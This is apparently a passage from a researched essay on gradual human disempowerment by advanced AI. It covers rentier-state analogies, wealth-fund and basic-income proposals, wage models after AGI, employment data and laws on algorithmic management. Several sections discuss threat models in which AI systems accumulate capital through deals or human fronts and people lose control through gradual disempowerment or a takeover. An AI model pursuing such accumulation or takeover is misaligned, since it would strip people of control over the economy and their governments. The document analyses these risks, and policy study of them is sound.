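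Like oil, advanced AI would take enormous capital to develop, would probably be controlled by a few companies and states, and would earn money without much help from the population. Drago and Laine think it would affect governments more strongly than oil does. Oil can run out, which gives rulers some reason to prepare people for other work, and even an oil state needs human drillers, clerks and soldiers. They suggest watching where governments get their money, because the curse would be taking hold if taxes on AI companies came to dominate budgets as oil dominates Saudi Arabia's. Oil supplies about 75% of Saudi revenue, whereas corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022.

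They also use schools to answer the claim that some jobs will always need a human. Parents may well want a human teacher, but a state that gains nothing from an educated workforce has no financial reason to pay for one.

Oil states differ widely in how they treat their citizens, as Drago and Laine acknowledge, so the comparison is evidence only of a tendency. It is also better evidence about money than about power, because a fall in income tax does not take away anyone's vote. Drago and Laine answer that in autocracies, surveillance and cheap drones would let rulers detect and defeat a revolt. They are more hopeful about countries that already have strong democratic institutions, as Norway did before it found oil.

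They also give a much older example of incentives shaping politics, taken from the political scientists MacInnes and colleagues. Because bronze was scarce, only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated everyone else. Ironworking later made it possible to arm much of the population, after which power spread and economic inequality fell. An army of machines might reverse this change.

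The proposed remedies aim to keep people useful for as long as possible and to strengthen democracy in the meantime. Developers would build tools that make workers more productive instead of agents that replace them. Small firms would keep their own data and run their own models, and eventually everyone would have an AI agent that earned income for them. Policymakers would forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards.

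Drago and Laine also want rapid work on defences against disasters, such as the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They want this partly because they expect governments to respond to an AI-assisted catastrophe by putting AI under central control, which would leave everyone else dependent on whoever controlled it.

In April 2025 they expected people to stay useful for at least a few years, and they do not claim that this can last forever. Once people are no longer useful, the plan relies on ownership and democratic institutions, the protections they expect the curse to weaken. The ban on AI ownership could also be hard to enforce. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Kulveit and colleagues about the danger but objects to a similar proposal of theirs, pointing out that many people would agree to act as a front for an AI system. Kulveit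 and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Duvenaud's later case and his odds

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because free and educated citizens made those states rich and strong: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." People whose only income was a public payment could get richer only by campaigning for a bigger one. He thinks governments would restrict protest to survive if 30% or 40% of the population had time to block roads all day. People might also care less about one another's freedom to campaign, because a larger payment for one group could mean a smaller one for another. He admits that this last point fails if people together can win a larger total.

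When the host, Rob Wiblin, asked Duvenaud for his probability of doom, he said 70% to 80%, and defined doom as a world in 2100 that has lost almost everything he values. The estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment. In the future he considers most likely, people lose some of their power gradually, then lose the rest through a failure of alignment or a faster takeover.

Duvenaud's estimate also depends heavily on his values. If he thought a world of flourishing non-human competitors was a good outcome, he would put the probability of doom at only 5% or 10%. Someone could therefore accept his whole account of what will happen and still reject the higher number. Both numbers are personal judgements, and Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in the social sciences. He also says he cannot conclusively explain how people would lose even a small permanent income from the machine economy.

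### Three premises that carry the argument

The argument depends on AI replacing nearly all human work, people failing to coordinate against the consequences, and rulers looking after only those they need.

The argument requires people to be almost entirely replaced, because even a small remainder of human work could be valuable. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a few years of rising pay would not refute the argument. But Drago and Laine mention another scenario from Korinek and Suh, in which the human share of tasks falls sharply and then levels off. Wages drop in that scenario too, but later recover.

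Drago and Laine also quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. So someone can take the danger seriously and still think wages will probably stay above that level for another two decades.

Comparative advantage gives economists a general reason to expect some human work to survive. Even if AI were better at everything, its owners could gain by using it where its lead was largest and paying people to do the rest. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks the hassle of employing people could outweigh the gain. He says employers would not want 12-year-olds at a dollar an hour even if it were legal, and they may come to see adults as similarly unreliable. A hospital would look irresponsible if it let a human surgeon operate when a machine was safer.

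People who accept the argument disagree about coordination. Duvenaud compares the problem to the First World War, which people saw coming and still failed to prevent. He suspects that only strong global coordination can produce a stable good outcome, but he also fears being locked into a bad one. Drago and Laine distrust any central authority with that much power and doubt that new methods of cooperation will arrive in time.

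*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, is more optimistic about coordination. It argues that only a few states and companies lead in AI, that they deal with each other repeatedly, and that honest AI advisers could warn them where competition was taking them. It adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond once people understand it better. Duvenaud agrees that good AI advice is the biggest reason for hope, but replies that governments may not let the public have AI that is good at organising opposition, and that people's influence may run out before their ability to coordinate improves. His point about timing is the more convincing of the two, because people who had already lost their influence could not act on a warning.

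Drago and Laine bluntly state the premise that powerful actors do not care about people out of goodness. But the reasons they list for why states came to treat people better include the moral ideas of the Enlightenment and greater wealth, as well as incentives. Kulveit and colleagues need only the milder claim that institutions drift away from serving people they can do without. Duvenaud grants that keeping people alive might be very cheap for a rich machine economy, in which case a little goodwill would be enough. People would then have food and housing but no power, like the slave with the kind master in Pettit's example.

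### Whether everyone would lose power or only most people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary people could lose their influence, but questions how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose theirs. If AI is aligned, a few dozen people would control the most powerful systems and could ask them for honest advice. They would learn that competition was about to take away their power, and would have good reason to make a deal. If this criticism is right, the argument shows that power would become concentrated among a few people. The essay's guess is that a total loss of human power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

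Duvenaud answers that leaders might keep their titles but lose their freedom to choose. He expects politicians to pass on advice from AI systems, and he expects competition from other countries to force any party in office to disempower its own population. He compares people who own a machine economy without running it to kings who once held absolute power and became figureheads. Mowshowitz adds a premise that he thinks the original paper left unstated. He argues that people will let AI systems act alone because autonomous systems get better results, and that anyone who refuses will lose to someone who doesn't.

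These replies work better for a company with many rivals than for a government with one or two. Some of Duvenaud's claims also favour the criticism. If governments keep the best AI for themselves and give the public a restricted version, the people who run the government stay in power. He also thinks a coup could follow a period of gradual disempowerment, and that would leave somebody in charge too.

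The economist Tyler Cowen objected on other grounds in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He asked when humans were ever in control. He wrote that an individual already has almost no bargaining power if the rest of society unites against them, but that societies rarely unite in that way. He saw no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to collude against humans, and thought lasting checks and balances were much more likely.

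Mowshowitz replied that the argument involves no collusion. He is right about this, since Kulveit and colleagues explicitly describe a loss of power that nobody coordinates. Checks and balances between strong parties may also do little to protect a weak one. Duvenaud imagines a monkey in a jungle beside a growing city. A single city government could decide to protect the jungle, but if the city grows plot by plot, each new neighbour has a reason to take a little more of the jungle.

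Which outcome is more likely may therefore depend on the number of competitors. The critical essay's attempt at a convincing story in which everyone loses power assumes about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI products. Agreements are hard to keep among so many rivals, and people who insist on honest, obedient AI become a shrinking minority. If there are only a few competitors, agreement is easier and some humans probably stay in charge. Drago and Laine's plan to spread AI widely would make rule by a few people less likely, but it would also add competitors.

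## The view that people can keep control through ownership, votes or work

Drago and Laine fall back on ownership and democratic institutions once people are no longer useful, but without much confidence in either. Others are more hopeful. Some expect AI to do nearly all the work and think people can live well and stay in charge if they own the AI or can tax it. Others expect people to keep earning wages, in which case society may not need a new way to share wealth. Someone could reject either of these arguments and still accept the other.

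### A fund that owns shares for everyone

A public wealth fund is a pool of shares and other assets that a government holds for its citizens, who may receive part of the returns. Alaska built one with oil money and pays its residents from it every year. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a similar fund for AI. The Next Web (2026) reported that AI companies would supply some of the money, and that the fund would invest in AI firms and other businesses that adopt AI, then pay the returns directly to Americans. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as early and exploratory.

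The proposal leaves open how the fund would get its first assets. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels points to an idea that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested elsewhere. Under it, companies above a certain size would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If the fund never sold any, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 28.

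Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest American AI companies, payable in shares. His office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund a year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. That is much less than a wage. To pay everyone $30,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would have to be about thirty times as large. Sanders hopes that the companies will grow enough to support a decent standard of living. If their value falls instead, the payments would presumably fall too.

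The bill would also give the public votes in the companies. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that the bill provides for seats on company boards as well, and that the companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

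Paying people could conflict with keeping votes. If a company pays no dividends, the fund can only pay people by selling shares, and it loses votes with every sale. A fund that started with 50% of a company and sold 5% of its holding each year would own 30% after ten years.

Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but President Trump could still veto it. Trump prefers voluntary stakes, and *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes talks about one. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), even 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow.

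Owning shares in AI companies could make the government a more timid regulator. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may be looking for insurance against regulation. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, worries that a government with shares in the leading companies would protect them from new competitors. Voters could have the same conflict of interest. Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow AI down, but people who live on dividends from AI companies would lose income if they did.

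### Shares in each person's name, or a payment from taxes

Universal capital, also called basic capital, would give each person their own account of shares. Gardels supports the idea because the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of all shares, so most people gain little when companies grow. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommends extending existing capital accounts to more people if AI pushes unemployment to about 5%. These accounts can currently hold only index funds, which own a little of many established companies, and Anthropic would let them hold stakes in AI companies too. The Trump administration has discussed similar ideas, including putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", a type of investment account for children, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*.

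A government would find it harder to confiscate people's accounts than to cut next year's dividend from a fund. But people who can sell their shares may have to do so in a bad month, and would then own nothing. The government could forbid early sales, but that would give people less say over their own property. Account holders would also have a claim to the money but almost no control over the companies, because the manager of an index fund usually casts the votes.

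A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in June 2026 that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for one. Anthropic regards basic income and public wealth funds as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment, but is less sure what the right policy would be in that case. A practical advantage of a tax is that it can reach companies founded after the law passed, so nobody has to choose the right shares in advance.

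A basic income gives people some control over their own lives, because someone with enough to live on can refuse a bad job, but it gives them no control over the companies whose taxes fund it. They can change the size of the payment only through elections. This protects them as long as voters keep their power in a state that no longer needs their work. If voters lose that power, people will depend on the government for their income as they once depended on an employer.

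O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues make a similar criticism in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). They belong to a school of economics that rejects growth as the goal of rich countries. They argue that redistributing income does not share out power because it leaves wealth unequal. They would turn the main AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, or replace them with a national or international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. They also favour worker cooperatives, although a company that has automated nearly everything would have few workers left to vote. They would use the gains from AI to pay for a job guarantee instead of a basic income, with public jobs in areas such as education and environmental restoration.

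Of these proposals, only the Sanders bill and collective ownership would give the public a direct say over AI companies. Under the Sanders bill, seven appointees would vote on the public's behalf on a few large questions, while managers or AI agents would make the other decisions.

### What happened to the landowners

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues on his blog that humanity could start out owning all the capital and still lose control of the economy without any violence or lawbreaking. He compares such owners to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Landowners held most of the capital and dominated politics, so they seemed well placed to own the new factories and railways, which needed enormous investment, but over the next one or two centuries they became minor or irrelevant.

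Millidge thinks this happened because new kinds of capital outgrew the old. Factories earned much more than farmland, and most of the growth went to new companies that the landowners did not own. Buying a little of everything would have been difficult, as it is even today, because nobody can invest in every start-up. Some of the best new businesses also needed little outside money. For example, an industrialist could borrow enough for one factory and use its profits to buy the next.

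The landowners also didn't know how much a factory could earn on their land. They knew what a field would yield, so they could take nearly everything a tenant farmer produced beyond his own needs. For example, a landlord might charge a farmer £100 a year for a field, the most the farmer could pay. A mill on the same field would earn £1,000 a year before rent, but a landlord who didn't know this might ask for only £150. The mill owner would keep £850 and could start looking for a second field. Millidge expects AI agents to accumulate their own capital in the same way, through deals whose value their human backers can't judge.

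Even small losses would eventually add up. If the old owners keep 99% of their share in each round of growth, they lose half of it after 69 rounds. If they keep only half each time, which Millidge considers generous by historical standards, they have less than 13% of their original share after three rounds. He doesn't say how long a round lasts, so we can't tell from these numbers when the losses would happen, but faster growth would make the rounds shorter.

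People could lose control before they lose wealth, as with the retired dentist and her parcel company. Millidge thinks that investors, who know much less about a company than its managers do, can usually prevent only the worst abuses, and that AI managers would be even harder to control.

The aristocrats, however, lost their position to other people. An AI system can take over humanity's wealth only if it can hold property, either directly or through a human front. Millidge proposes preventing populations of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. If governments managed this, wealth that one owner lost would go to another person. Inequality might get much worse, but people as a whole would not lose the economy to machines. Mowshowitz's point about people volunteering as fronts is a reason to doubt that governments would manage it.

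A tax on all large companies also answers part of the objection, because it includes new ones. If each year new owners take 5% of the public's share of the economy, and a levy like Altman's recovers 2.5% of everything the public does not own, the public's share settles at 2.5 ÷ 7.5, or one-third, instead of shrinking towards zero. A one-time tax like the one in the Sanders bill would not do this unless it also applied to companies that became large later. A fund that held only the leading AI companies of 2026 could end up with a shrinking share of the economy, like a family that owns a lot of farmland.

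It is harder to solve the problem of owners who don't understand their companies. People with pensions already own parts of companies they know nothing about, and auditors and courts limit how much the managers can take for themselves. AI advisers that worked for the owners might protect them better. But their advice would help only if owners could act on it without their companies losing customers.

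Millidge expects many people to do well. He thinks those who invest sensibly will probably get richer, human political power will last longer than human economic power, and welfare states may share out a large surplus. He could agree with OpenAI about household incomes in 2060 and still think people had lost control.

### Why people might still have paid work

The oldest reason to expect that people will still have work is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo described in 1817. A data centre might be able to write 100 legal summaries or 10 hospital care plans in an hour, while a nurse can write 2 summaries or 1 care plan. The data centre is better at both, but it gives up ten summaries for every care plan it writes, while the nurse gives up only two. As long as the data centre has more work than it can handle, both gain if the nurse writes care plans and trades them to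 the data centre for, say, five summaries each.

This shows that the nurse can find paid work, but not that she can live on the pay. Nobody will give her more than ten summaries for a plan, because the data centre could write a plan instead of ten summaries. If summaries become almost worthless, so does her plan. And if the data centre has spare capacity, it can write both the plan and the summaries.

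Some customers want a person to do the work, whatever the price. Computers have been better than the best human chess players since the 1990s, and people still pay to watch humans play. If people always spent 5% of national income on things they would accept only from a human, workers' share of national income could not fall below 5%. In an economy that grew from 100 to 1,000, those jobs alone would pay 50 in wages, not far below the 60 that all workers earned at the start. The customers would need money, though, and in a mostly automated economy much of it would come from shares or public payments.

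Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect ordinary work to change more than it disappears. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise production around it. When machines took over heavy labour, many people moved into operating the machines. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing part of human work to be telling AI what to do and monitoring the results. They think companies will have commercial reasons to keep people in control, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes.

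If they are right, people would direct AI instead of being directed by it, and would keep both their pay and a good deal of control. But directing AI may not employ as many people as doing the work did. If one accountant can direct agents that do the work of twenty, a firm needs twenty times as much business to keep all its accountants.

### Restrepo's model of wages after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works out what would happen to wages if the economy developed artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the amount of computing power kept growing. He defines AGI as the ability to do all human work with enough computing power.

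Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth cannot continue without, from supplementary work, which can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, and he gives hospitality and crafts as likely examples of supplementary work. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, because the compute needed to do it would cost more than the work is worth.

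Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage does not prevent AI from also doing the work that people specialise in. If AI produced more and more energy while people alone grew a fixed amount of food, the shortage of food would hold back the whole economy, and it would become profitable to use some of the compute to grow food. Restrepo points out that trade theory does not require both sides to specialise. A very large country that trades with a small one may produce both goods and set their prices, and AI would be in the large country's position.

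In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, the value of everything the economy produces, Y, is A × (Q + H). Q is the total amount of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the value of what one more unit of compute can produce. Each worker earns A times the compute needed to replace them, so labour's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H). If the population is stable, H stays the same while Q grows, so this share tends towards zero even though wages do not.

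Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's computers together can perform about 10^21. On those numbers, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all the machines. If machine capacity doubled every year, it would match human capacity after 16 to 23 years, and the labour share would then be one-half. This is only an illustration, because AI may need far less compute than a brain to do the same job.

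Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could in principle move to a zone without AI and produce what they produce today, so an efficient economy has to pay them at least that much. The argument requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If people in the zone had to bid against data centres for land and electricity, they might produce less than they do now. Restrepo thinks AI would help by increasing the supply of energy and usable land, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would be outbid.

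The result also applies only to workers as a group. If compute is scarce during the transition, employers automate tasks gradually and total wages rise. If compute is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

### A job that AI can do for $3 an hour

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour, and an AI system can do an hour of her work equally well for $3 of computing. No employer would then have a reason to pay her more than $3 an hour, or $6,000 for a full year of 2,000 hours. That wage is below the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, so her job would probably disappear rather than become badly paid.

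In Restrepo's model, the bookkeeper moves to the work that would take the most compute to replace. If a machine could do home care for $20 an hour, she could earn up to $20 as a carer, or less if many other bookkeepers also became carers. How well she lives also depends on prices. If AI made everything ten times cheaper to produce, $3 would buy what $30 buys now. But rent depends partly on the price of land. If rent used to take $10 of every $30 she earned and did not fall, a wage of $3 would cover less than a third of it.

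The labour share falls even if she does fairly well. Suppose the economy produces $50 for every hour that people work. Her old wage of $30 an hour was 60% of that, and she now earns $20 as a carer. If more compute raises output to $500 and then $5,000 an hour, her wage falls to 4% of output and then 0.4%. She can still buy as much as when she became a carer, but the economy has grown a hundredfold.

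She has also lost her bargaining power, because if she goes on strike, her employer can use the machine for the same $20 an hour. Restrepo observes that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." Human work could therefore keep its price without giving people the implicit control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Nearly all the income would go to the owners of compute. Restrepo suggests sharing it through a universal income or by treating compute as a public resource, so his version of the argument from work also depends on the argument from ownership.

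Others doubt that the distant future in his model is much of a guide to the next hundred years. The hosts of the Empiricrafting podcast concluded that work with social or physical limits on automation would probably keep the labour share above zero for centuries. One host gave a 70% chance that wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and raised it to 71% after discussing the paper. However, a labour share above zero could still be as small as the carer's 0.4%.

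### What has happened to jobs so far

Employment studies from 2026 show no collapse in human work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Because the 19% is a relative gap, it doesn't mean that 19% of these jobs disappeared. If young people's employment in less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, the gap would mean a fall of about 11% in the most exposed ones. The gap has widened steadily since the first version of the study in August 2025, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

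According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on hiring of young people in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only in November of that year, so AI may not explain all of the change. If hiring of young people fell just as much in jobs with little exposure to AI, another cause would be more likely.

Companies' expectations also leave it unclear whether AI will reduce total employment. A euro-area survey by the Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect more employment growth. But in an early 2026 survey of about 7,000 French firms, reported by Genre and Parpais, firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Both could be true if growing companies are quicker to adopt AI and would have hired even more people without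 it. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), by economists at the French treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of AI.

The slow change in companies supports Narayanan and Kapoor, and so does the steady employment of experienced workers, who may be the ones directing AI. But the same pattern also fits Drago and Laine's forecast that firms will first stop hiring juniors and later replace more senior staff. If they are right, the gap should spread to older workers as AI improves. If experienced workers are instead keeping their jobs because they direct AI, their employment should hold up, and companies will eventually have to train some young people to succeed them.

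AI agents are improving much faster than companies are changing. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the difficulty of the tasks AI models can complete has doubled about every seven months, but caution that the trend may not hold for real-world work. This makes directing AI look less secure as a career, because agents can also learn to plan work and check results. A bank or hospital might still employ a person to take legal responsibility for the agent's decisions. That person would have control only if they had the authority to stop the agent and could tell when it was wrong, which may be difficult if they have never done the work themselves.

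## The view that the danger is employers' power over workers

The packer who has 37 seconds for each box already takes instructions from software, whatever happens to the economy later. Many unions and labour scholars, and some political philosophers, begin with workers like her. They accept that machines manage people, but argue that the power belongs to employers, who buy the software, choose its targets and keep most of the savings. In their view, the danger is still that employers answer to nobody, and software gives those employers better tools.

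People who hold this view focus on the employer rather than the machine, and a dispute over a firing in Baltimore shows why. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the US labour board about a warehouse worker the company had dismissed. The letter, quoted in SmarterArticles' blog post *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), described a system that tracks each person's speed and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without input from supervisors. Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system and that software did not fire people. On either account, Amazon had decided how fast workers had to be and what would happen to those who were too slow.

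### The firm as a government

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made the best-known case for this view in *Private Government* (2017), a book that has little to do with software. She defines a government as any body that can give people orders and punish them for disobeying. A government is private, in her sense, when the people under it have no say in how it runs and no standing to demand that it consider their interests.

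Anderson compares an ordinary American company to a communist dictatorship. In her description, everyone has a superior, orders can change without notice, and nobody can vote out the people at the top, who own all the equipment and plan production centrally. Most American employers can dismiss people for almost any reason or for none, which lets them punish what someone does at home or posts online. Her examples include Apple shop workers who lost up to half an hour a day, unpaid, waiting for the company to search their bags.

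She accepts that large organisations need managers, and objects only to managers who owe nothing to the people they manage. She lists four things that can protect people from any government: the ability to leave, the rule of law, guaranteed rights, and a voice in decisions. An American worker without a union can leave and has some legal rights, such as protection against racial discrimination, but usually has little other protection.

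### Domination through an app

In *Algorithmic Domination in the Gig Economy* (2022), James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad applied the idea of domination to ride-hailing and food delivery. They define algorithmic domination as being subject to a dominating power that works largely or wholly through an algorithm. In their account, the masters are a company's owners and managers, and the algorithm is part of the arrangement through which they dominate workers. It lets a few managers dominate thousands of people they never meet.

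Suppose a driver earns $40 an hour through an app, well above what she could make elsewhere. She knows the company ranks drivers, but not how. Refusing a long trip might lower her ranking, and so might a complaint or a week's holiday. Because she cannot tell what is safe, she accepts nearly everything, and the company gets more obedience than written rules would have required. Pettit's slave is in a similar position, since he must keep guessing what will please his master.

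The app may also set pay separately for each person. Companies can use detailed data on workers to pay them different amounts for similar work, which the legal scholar Veena Dubal calls algorithmic wage discrimination. If the app offers our driver $14 for a trip and would have offered her neighbour $11, neither can see the other's price. They have no common rate to bargain over, and a driver who gets a run of low offers can't tell whether demand is weak or the company is punishing her.

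Automatic suspension does the most to make good pay insecure. If a passenger falsely accuses a driver of being drunk, the app can lock her out before anyone hears her side. At $40 an hour, missing a week of five eight-hour days costs her $1,600, even if the company then apologises and lets her back. A higher rate would increase what the company can take away by suspending her, but a rule requiring evidence and a hearing before any suspension would make her income more secure.

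### Leaving, and the case for a fairer boss

The usual reply is that a dominated worker can quit. In a response to Anderson's book, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that competition for staff gives employers good reason to treat people well. An employer's freedom to dismiss people can also help workers, for instance when the employer fires a colleague who harasses them. App drivers seem able to leave even more easily, since they can log off mid-afternoon and open a rival's app.

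Anderson compares the reply that workers can quit to denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate. The comparison is unfair to employers, because changing jobs is far easier than changing countries, but quitting still costs money. A warehouse worker on $20 an hour who takes six weeks to find another full-time job loses $4,800 in pay. In most of the United States she would get no unemployment benefit if she left simply because she disliked the rules, and she might lose her health insurance. Leaving also protects her only if other employers have different rules. If the three large warehouses near her city all time every scan, she will still be timed when she moves from one to another.

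The claim that software can be fairer than a bad boss has some merit. Supervisors have favourites and bad moods, and some are bigots, whereas a program can apply one standard to everybody and record its decisions. In principle, this could reduce domination. If an employer published its rules, kept to them and let workers challenge mistakes, workers would have something close to the rule of law, which they seldom have under a foreman.

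Few systems work like that, because the employer can usually hide the rule and change it overnight. A consistent system can also make the same mistake about everyone of a certain kind. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, that because her voice is hoarse, she struggles with software that scores her empathy. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes delivery-van cameras that marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, which cost some drivers a bonus. Nearly half of the employers in the European survey that Aloisi and De Stefano cite do not trust AI with staffing decisions.

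### What European law requires

Europe's most specific rules protect the workers whom Muldoon and Raekstad wrote about. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, so the app could not lock out our driver by itself. The platform must give her written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks. Its reviewers must have the training and authority to overrule the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Platforms also may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or try to predict whether they will join a union.

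These rules on automated decisions cover self-employed couriers as well as employees. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, also describe a rebuttable presumption of employment, under which the company must prove that a worker is not its employee if the facts point to control by the platform. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an essay on Germany's plans, cites the EU institutions' estimate that more than 28 million people work through such platforms.

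The directive does not cover workers outside platform work, such as a warehouse packer, however closely a scanner tracks her. Countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and some were slow. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reported in May that the German government was still drafting its law and had no plans to extend it beyond platform work. CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, an undated guide by another law firm, found that Hungary had taken no steps to adopt the directive. Where a country has not passed a law, a courier generally cannot sue a private platform under the directive itself.

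The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a wider reach, covering employees and contractors in every industry. Since 2018 it has given people in the EU a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. The right does not apply to decisions in which a human takes a real part. Aloisi and De Stefano also point out that a system can satisfy data-protection rules while setting unreasonable targets and unfair schedules.

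The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has banned most systems that infer workers' emotions since February 2025. It also classes AI for hiring, promotion, dismissal and monitoring as high-risk. Employers who use such AI will have to tell workers beforehand and assign competent people with the authority to oversee the systems. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027. They do not require a person to make each decision, and they do not cover software too simple to count as AI, which might include a fixed rule that issues a warning after 30 idle minutes.

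The European Commission has planned a Quality Jobs Act to close some of these gaps, but by the end of November 2026 it had not adopted a proposal. Aloisi and De Stefano reported that the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt one in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission had not confirmed whether there would be one directive or several laws, so it was not yet clear exactly what the act would ban or whom it would cover.

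Aloisi and De Stefano want it to cover ordinary workplaces, require risk assessments, ban intrusive surveillance and guarantee independent human review. Susanna Salovaara, who directs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, told Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) that she feared the political climate would weaken the rules. Even a strong proposal would take time. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and countries did not have to apply it until five years later. At that pace, warehouse workers would not get these protections until the end of 2031.

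### California's law on "robo bosses"

California moved faster, although in 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have limited the use of AI in discipline, dismissal and scheduling. According to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, he found it too broad, partly a duplicate of existing rules, and potentially harmful to business. On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower bill, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) wrote in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other US state had such a ban.

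From 1 July 2027, an employer in California may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system. The employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. If the reviewer finds the result inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use it. Employers also may not act against workers because software predicts that they will exercise their legal rights.

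The legislature weakened the bill considerably before passing it. The June 2026 version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, covered independent contractors and the "deactivation" of their accounts, required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, and gave workers the right to a copy of twelve months of their data. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the successive texts, shows that lawmakers changed "worker" to "employee" in most places, removed deactivation from the main rules, and replaced the copy of the data with a description. An earlier version let workers sue on their own behalf, but only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the final law.

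The Act therefore does not cover app drivers, whom California law treats as contractors, though they have had a way to unionise since January 2026. It also exempts some defence and aerospace work, and a union can waive it in a contract that provides its own protection from algorithmic management. The Act does not restrict software that sets schedules or pay unless using the software breaks another law.

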